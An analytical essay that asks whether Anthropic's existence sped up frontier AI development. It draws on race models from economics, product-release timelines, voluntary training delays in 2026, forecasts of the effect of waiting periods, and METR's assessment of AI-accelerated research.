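Launching ChatGPT early moved up the publicity much more than the technology. GPT-4, the more capable model, still came out in March 2023, the month OpenAI's managers had been considering. Any effect on the frontier had to come later, from competitors committing money and staff a few months sooner. One estimate is that a year of earlier publicity brings advanced AI forward by half a year. At that rate, three and a half months would bring it forward by less than two months.

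### Products

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed that it would never start such a race itself. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, got the impression from talking to Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier, and at least one other early investor had the same impression. They understood that the company would build models near the frontier for safety research but release a model only after a competitor had released one as capable. Some employees have since said that this was a priority at the time but never a commitment. Anthropic did write in March 2023 that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities.

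The first two Claude models fitted this expectation. Claude 2, in July 2023, could read much longer documents than ChatGPT but was otherwise weaker than GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and described as an advance on the frontier, did not fit the expectation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed in June and became popular with programmers.

Rivals' products then began to follow Anthropic's more closely. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of Claude that could operate a computer, and in January 2025 OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. In February 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Code, which writes and runs software from a programmer's terminal. OpenAI released a similar tool, Codex CLI, in April, and Google released Gemini CLI in June. The order of release doesn't prove that Anthropic's products prompted its rivals'. Companies often work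 on the same obvious idea at once, and the two months between Claude Code and Codex CLI left little time to design a product from scratch.

More direct evidence comes from late 2025, when Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code. Daily Sabah reported that OpenAI, which earned much of its revenue from consumers, responded by concentrating on business software and moving more resources into its own coding product, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the evaluation company Arena, said people now expect OpenAI to follow every Anthropic release, "and vice versa".

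OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's success with them. Anthropic spent about three years catching up overall, and for most of that time it reacted to OpenAI more often than it led. Mowshowitz thought in June 2024 that Anthropic must have made the race somewhat faster, but that the effect might be small and would shrink as more companies joined. If OpenAI was already going as fast as it could, Anthropic could not have sped it up much.

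OpenAI's move into coding also partly redirected existing effort, since the engineers it put on Codex had been doing other work, which presumably slowed down. But coding tools affect the frontier more than most products do, because the labs use them to build their next models. If Claude Code led OpenAI to build a better Codex six months sooner, OpenAI's own researchers also had a better tool that much earlier.

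Even if Anthropic had not existed, someone would have built coding agents. GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code, had used OpenAI's models since 2021, and the market was obvious. But coding agents would probably have arrived later and improved more slowly, since OpenAI didn't increase its effort on them until late 2025, when Anthropic was ahead.

### Competition

Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, attributes the race towards ever more powerful models to the split between OpenAI and Anthropic. Since long before AI labs existed, economists have studied the general question of whether another competitor makes everyone work harder. Two of the best-known economic models lead to opposite conclusions about effort but the same conclusion about speed.

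In both models, several identical firms compete to make one discovery, and the first to make it wins a prize worth *V*. A firm that spends *x* has a chance *h*(*x*) of succeeding in any short period, and more spending raises this chance by less and less. The chances of the firm's rivals add up to *a*, and the firm discounts future money at rate *r*.

Glenn Loury's model, from 1979, has each firm pay for its research in one sum at the start. Its expected profit is

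*V* *h*(*x*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*)) − *x*

The fraction is the value of the prize multiplied by the firm's discounted chance of winning it. Adding a rival raises *a*, which makes the prize harder to win, but the firm still pays all of *x*. Research becomes a worse investment, so each firm spends less.

In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption. Their firms pay *x* continuously, and stop when somebody makes the discovery:

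(*V* *h*(*x*) − *x*) / (*r* + *a* + *h*(*x*))

Now another rival reduces a firm's expected costs as well as its expected prize, because the race will probably end sooner and the firm will have fewer bills to pay. Waiting is also riskier, since a rival may win in the meantime. Each firm therefore spends more.

Suppose two firms are competing, there is no discounting, and a firm must spend four times as much to double its chance of success. If a third firm joins, each firm spends 11% less in Loury's model but 44% more per month in Lee and Wilde's. The expected wait for the discovery falls in both, by 29% in Loury's model and 44% in Lee and Wilde's. It falls in Loury's model because the third firm's attempts more than make up for the reduced effort of the other two.

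AI companies have both upfront and continuing costs. Data centres roughly fit Loury's assumption, because a company commits billions of dollars before it knows who will win. But salaries, electricity and rented chips are continuing costs, and a company can move researchers and computing capacity between projects within weeks. Even chips a company owns are only partly a sunk cost, because it can rent them out, as xAI reportedly did to Anthropic. Lee and Wilde's assumption therefore fits the labs' month-to-month decisions better, and it matches OpenAI's behaviour in November 2022 and late 2025, when pressure from Anthropic led it to work harder. Loury's fits better when a company is deciding whether to build a data centre that will open in three years.

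Both models also fit poorly because no single discovery ends the AI race. A company that comes second can copy much of what the winner did and still sell its own product, so it loses less than it would in either model. That weakens the motive to hurry, although a winner that could use its AI system to build the next one might keep its lead.

Both models also assume that a new firm brings its own resources. In the short run, Anthropic's chips and researchers come partly from a limited supply that OpenAI and Google would otherwise use. Three labs that repeat one another's experiments could therefore make less progress than two with the same total compute. Over several years the limited supply matters less, because manufacturers respond to higher demand by making more chips, and more people train as researchers.

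One firm's departure matters less when there are more competitors. With seven equal firms instead of three, it would lengthen the expected wait by about 10% in Loury's version of the example and 18% in Lee and Wilde's. This is why some critics who think Anthropic's founding sped up the field considerably also think its presence now adds only a little speed. In 2022, Anthropic was one of very few companies that could make OpenAI hurry, but OpenAI now also faces pressure from Google, xAI and several Chinese developers.

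## How large the effect might be

The effect of closing a leading lab depends on the size of its lead and on how its rivals respond. An example with invented numbers shows how much the response matters. The leading company would reach some capability in 12 months and the next company in 15, but the leader closes today. If the rivals' speed then changes by a fraction *s*, the runner-up arrives in month 15 / (1 + *s*), and

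net delay = 15 / (1 + *s*) − 12

| Rivals' speed | Capability arrives in month | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| 25% faster | 12 | none |
| 10% faster | 13.6 | 1.6 months |
| no change | 15 | 3 months |
| 10% slower | 16.7 | 4.7 months |
| 25% slower | 20 | 8 months |

Two people who agree that the lead is three months can still disagree about whether the closure delays progress by eight months or not at all, if they expect rivals to respond differently. The rivals' response matters even more for distant capabilities, because a change in speed has longer to add up. If the leader were 36 months from a capability and the runner-up 39, rivals would need to speed up by only about 8% to cancel the delay.

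The research-race models give a rough idea of how the remaining firms would respond, if a firm's monthly chance of success can stand in for its speed. When one of three equal firms leaves, each of the others becomes about 6% faster in Loury's model and 17% slower in Lee and Wilde's. In the example, the delay is about two months in Loury's model and six in Lee and Wilde's. With seven firms at the start, the delay is two or three months.

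A pause that can end early carries less risk than a closure. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version in which one company stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others do not follow. Suppose the leader in the example pauses for two months. If nobody reacts, the leader still reaches the capability first, in month 14, two months late. If the rivals become 10% faster, one of them gets there about 11 days before the leader, and the net delay is 1.6 months. If the rivals join and the pause grows to a year, the delay is a year. The leader therefore takes a small risk for a chance at a much longer delay, provided that its lead is longer than its pause and it can tell whether the others have stopped.

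### The voluntary delays of 2026

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily held back work. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

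Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November. It moved the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and better secure its weights (the numbers that make up the model). Ortutay reported that Amodei said the delay would grow if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed to another sacrifice in Amodei's essay, moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

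These steps slow different parts of a lab's work. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the company can still use it for research. Postponing pretraining delays one new model while researchers keep using the old ones. Transferring staff could have the most lasting effect, depending on how many people moved and what they had been doing.

It is too early to see how rivals will respond to Anthropic. On 3 December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but OpenAI had released it before Anthropic's announcement. Any model released in the next few weeks will also have been in training for some time. Changes in when rivals start training runs, how many chips they order or whom they hire would be better evidence, but companies rarely publish this information promptly.

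Anthropic had two months to respond to OpenAI's setback. It kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and then postponed its next training run. The commenter who mentioned the staff transfer suspects that Anthropic was under less pressure because OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount and Chinese developers were finding it harder to distil American models. If so, one lab's delay made another's easier. But Amodei attributes the postponement to a higher standard of alignment and security, and we can't tell from a single case how much each explanation contributed.

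Another commenter asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving to later stages of training anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would lose the company trust for little gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. Even a sincere postponement leaves Anthropic's chips and researchers free for other work on capabilities. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

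### What the forecasting models predict

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much these measures delay more powerful AI. In its model, AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their successors. Lifland says that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

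Lifland estimates how long waiting periods would delay two successive milestones. The first is an AI that can take over all AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence, shown in the last column below.

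| Waiting period | All AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

Both analyses use the same model, so their agreement is not independent evidence for it. Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions. His figures for the longer wait also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, assumptions he calls generous. Anthropic's 14-day commitment covers only models that advance the frontier.

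The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock point out is only slightly behind the new one. In a simplified calculation where AI assistance doubles the speed of research every year, a lab whose models are always 14 days out of date works at 97% of full speed, and one whose models are 60 days out of date works at 89%. If the speed doubles every two months instead, the figures fall to 85% and 50%. The same wait therefore slows research more as progress accelerates, which helps explain why the later milestones slip further. Each slightly late model also delays the one after it.

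Postponing pretraining has a smaller effect because the delay happens only once and other research continues. A training run postponed from November to January can also use what researchers learn in between.

Most proposals for a waiting period let training continue too. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring developers from using a new version of a model internally, except for safety tests, until a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor. They could keep training that version in the meantime. The paper argues that a ban on training would let better methods accumulate unused and encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

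A complete halt during each wait would gain more time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement and the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If all progress stopped for 14 days after each generation, the company would gain 84 days, which he still finds hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is less than half as much, and their 126 days for the longer wait is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped pacing would gain.

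### One company or all of them

These results describe a leading developer that follows a rule, and they would apply to the whole frontier only if its close rivals followed the rule too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the automation of coding, one of the AI Futures Project's milestones, by what the leading AI company would choose to do. When the group discusses policy in *How to pace the US frontier*, it means slowing every developer in a country or in the world. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is also a proposal for legislation, and Häggström complains that Amodei will not adopt it alone.

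If only Anthropic adopted the longer wait of 60 days, its rivals would limit the effect. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month by the time it wants to use that lead for alignment research. If that is right and the rivals did not change speed, the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by less than a month, not by 126 days. The rest of the delay would only put Anthropic further behind. Even the 14-day wait could use up the whole lead. The two to three days from the pretraining delay would still count in full, because they fit easily within the lead.

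The AI Futures model also leaves out important ways rivals could respond. ronbodkin (2026), who built a variant of the model, writes in *AI Takeoff* that the original assumes computing power grows along a fixed path, regardless of how AI progresses. If a rival orders more chips because Anthropic has paused, or cancels an order because it feels less pressure, the model does not capture the resulting change in computing power. The published delays also do not measure the effect of a lab closing.

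One uncertain assumption can shift the forecast dates by much more than any of these delays. ronbodkin distinguished two kinds of research judgement: knowing whether a small experiment will work at full scale, and knowing whether a better score makes a model more useful in practice. AI might improve more slowly at the second, which is harder to measure. When he assumed that it improves one-sixth as fast at the second as at the first, his forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work moved from June 2027 to February 2029. The delay from a policy may be less uncertain than the date, because the same assumption affects the forecasts with and without the policy. But if AI progress is slower, the newest model has less of an advantage over the previous one, so a waiting period of the same length would probably gain less time.

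### Half a year for every year

In a 2023 forum exchange among alignment researchers, one participant estimated that publicity arriving a year earlier would bring advanced AI forward by only half a year. The gain is less than a full year because progress also depends on chip production, investment, training people and building products. Impressive results speed these up, but each still takes time. The participant based the estimate on what seemed plausible, not on data.

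The same person argued, much as Amodei did three years later, that time is more valuable close to the arrival of dangerous systems, so the lost time matters less than it appears to. For example, if the field loses a year now but gains half a year later, when progress is slower than it would have been, the two cancel out if later time is twice as valuable. On this view, faster progress was probably beneficial on balance until around GPT-3 and harmful afterwards.

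The same reasoning applies in reverse to a lab that steps back. If its absence sets AI back a year, chips and trained people keep accumulating in the meantime, and the field later makes up half the loss. In 2023, this was a reason to expect little from stepping back. It is a weaker reason now if Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably be able to take over AI research in 2027, because a month of delay gained today would already come in the late period when extra time is valuable.

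Other participants doubted the factor of one half. Preliminary work on past technologies suggested that a large advance has no effect on the later rate of progress, in which case a field that gained a year would stay a year ahead. But the researchers had little data and had not done rigorous statistics. Critics also argued that the field might never have settled on large language models without GPT-2 and GPT-3, so developing those models earlier could have changed far more than the timing of progress. Since 2023, AI has also begun to do some of the work that used to require training more people, which could weaken one of the constraints on progress in the original argument.

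### Whether AI-assisted research makes the leader harder to replace

Anthropic would be harder to replace if its own models let it pull away from everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks has doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

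This surprised the forecasters whose model produced the delays above. In August, even under their most aggressive forecast, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. The 1.4 figure suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up, since the frontier as a whole seems to have sped up less than Anthropic did.

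The size of the effect depends heavily on whether rivals have sped up too. Suppose a rival is three months behind at the old pace. If only Anthropic doubles its speed, then after a year the rival is 15 months behind, measured at the old pace, and Anthropic has become very hard to replace. If both double their speed, the rival can reach Anthropic's present level in six weeks instead of three months, so closing Anthropic would delay reaching that level by less than before.

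Public models fit the second case better, because OpenAI was still releasing frontier models in November. But a private lead may be growing without showing up in public models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include its unreleased models. OpenAI may also have stronger unreleased models, which METR did not examine in this assessment.

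Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the cuts were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, Anthropic knows things about building AI quickly that its rivals don't. If the company closed, engineers who moved to those rivals would bring some of that knowledge, but not all of it.
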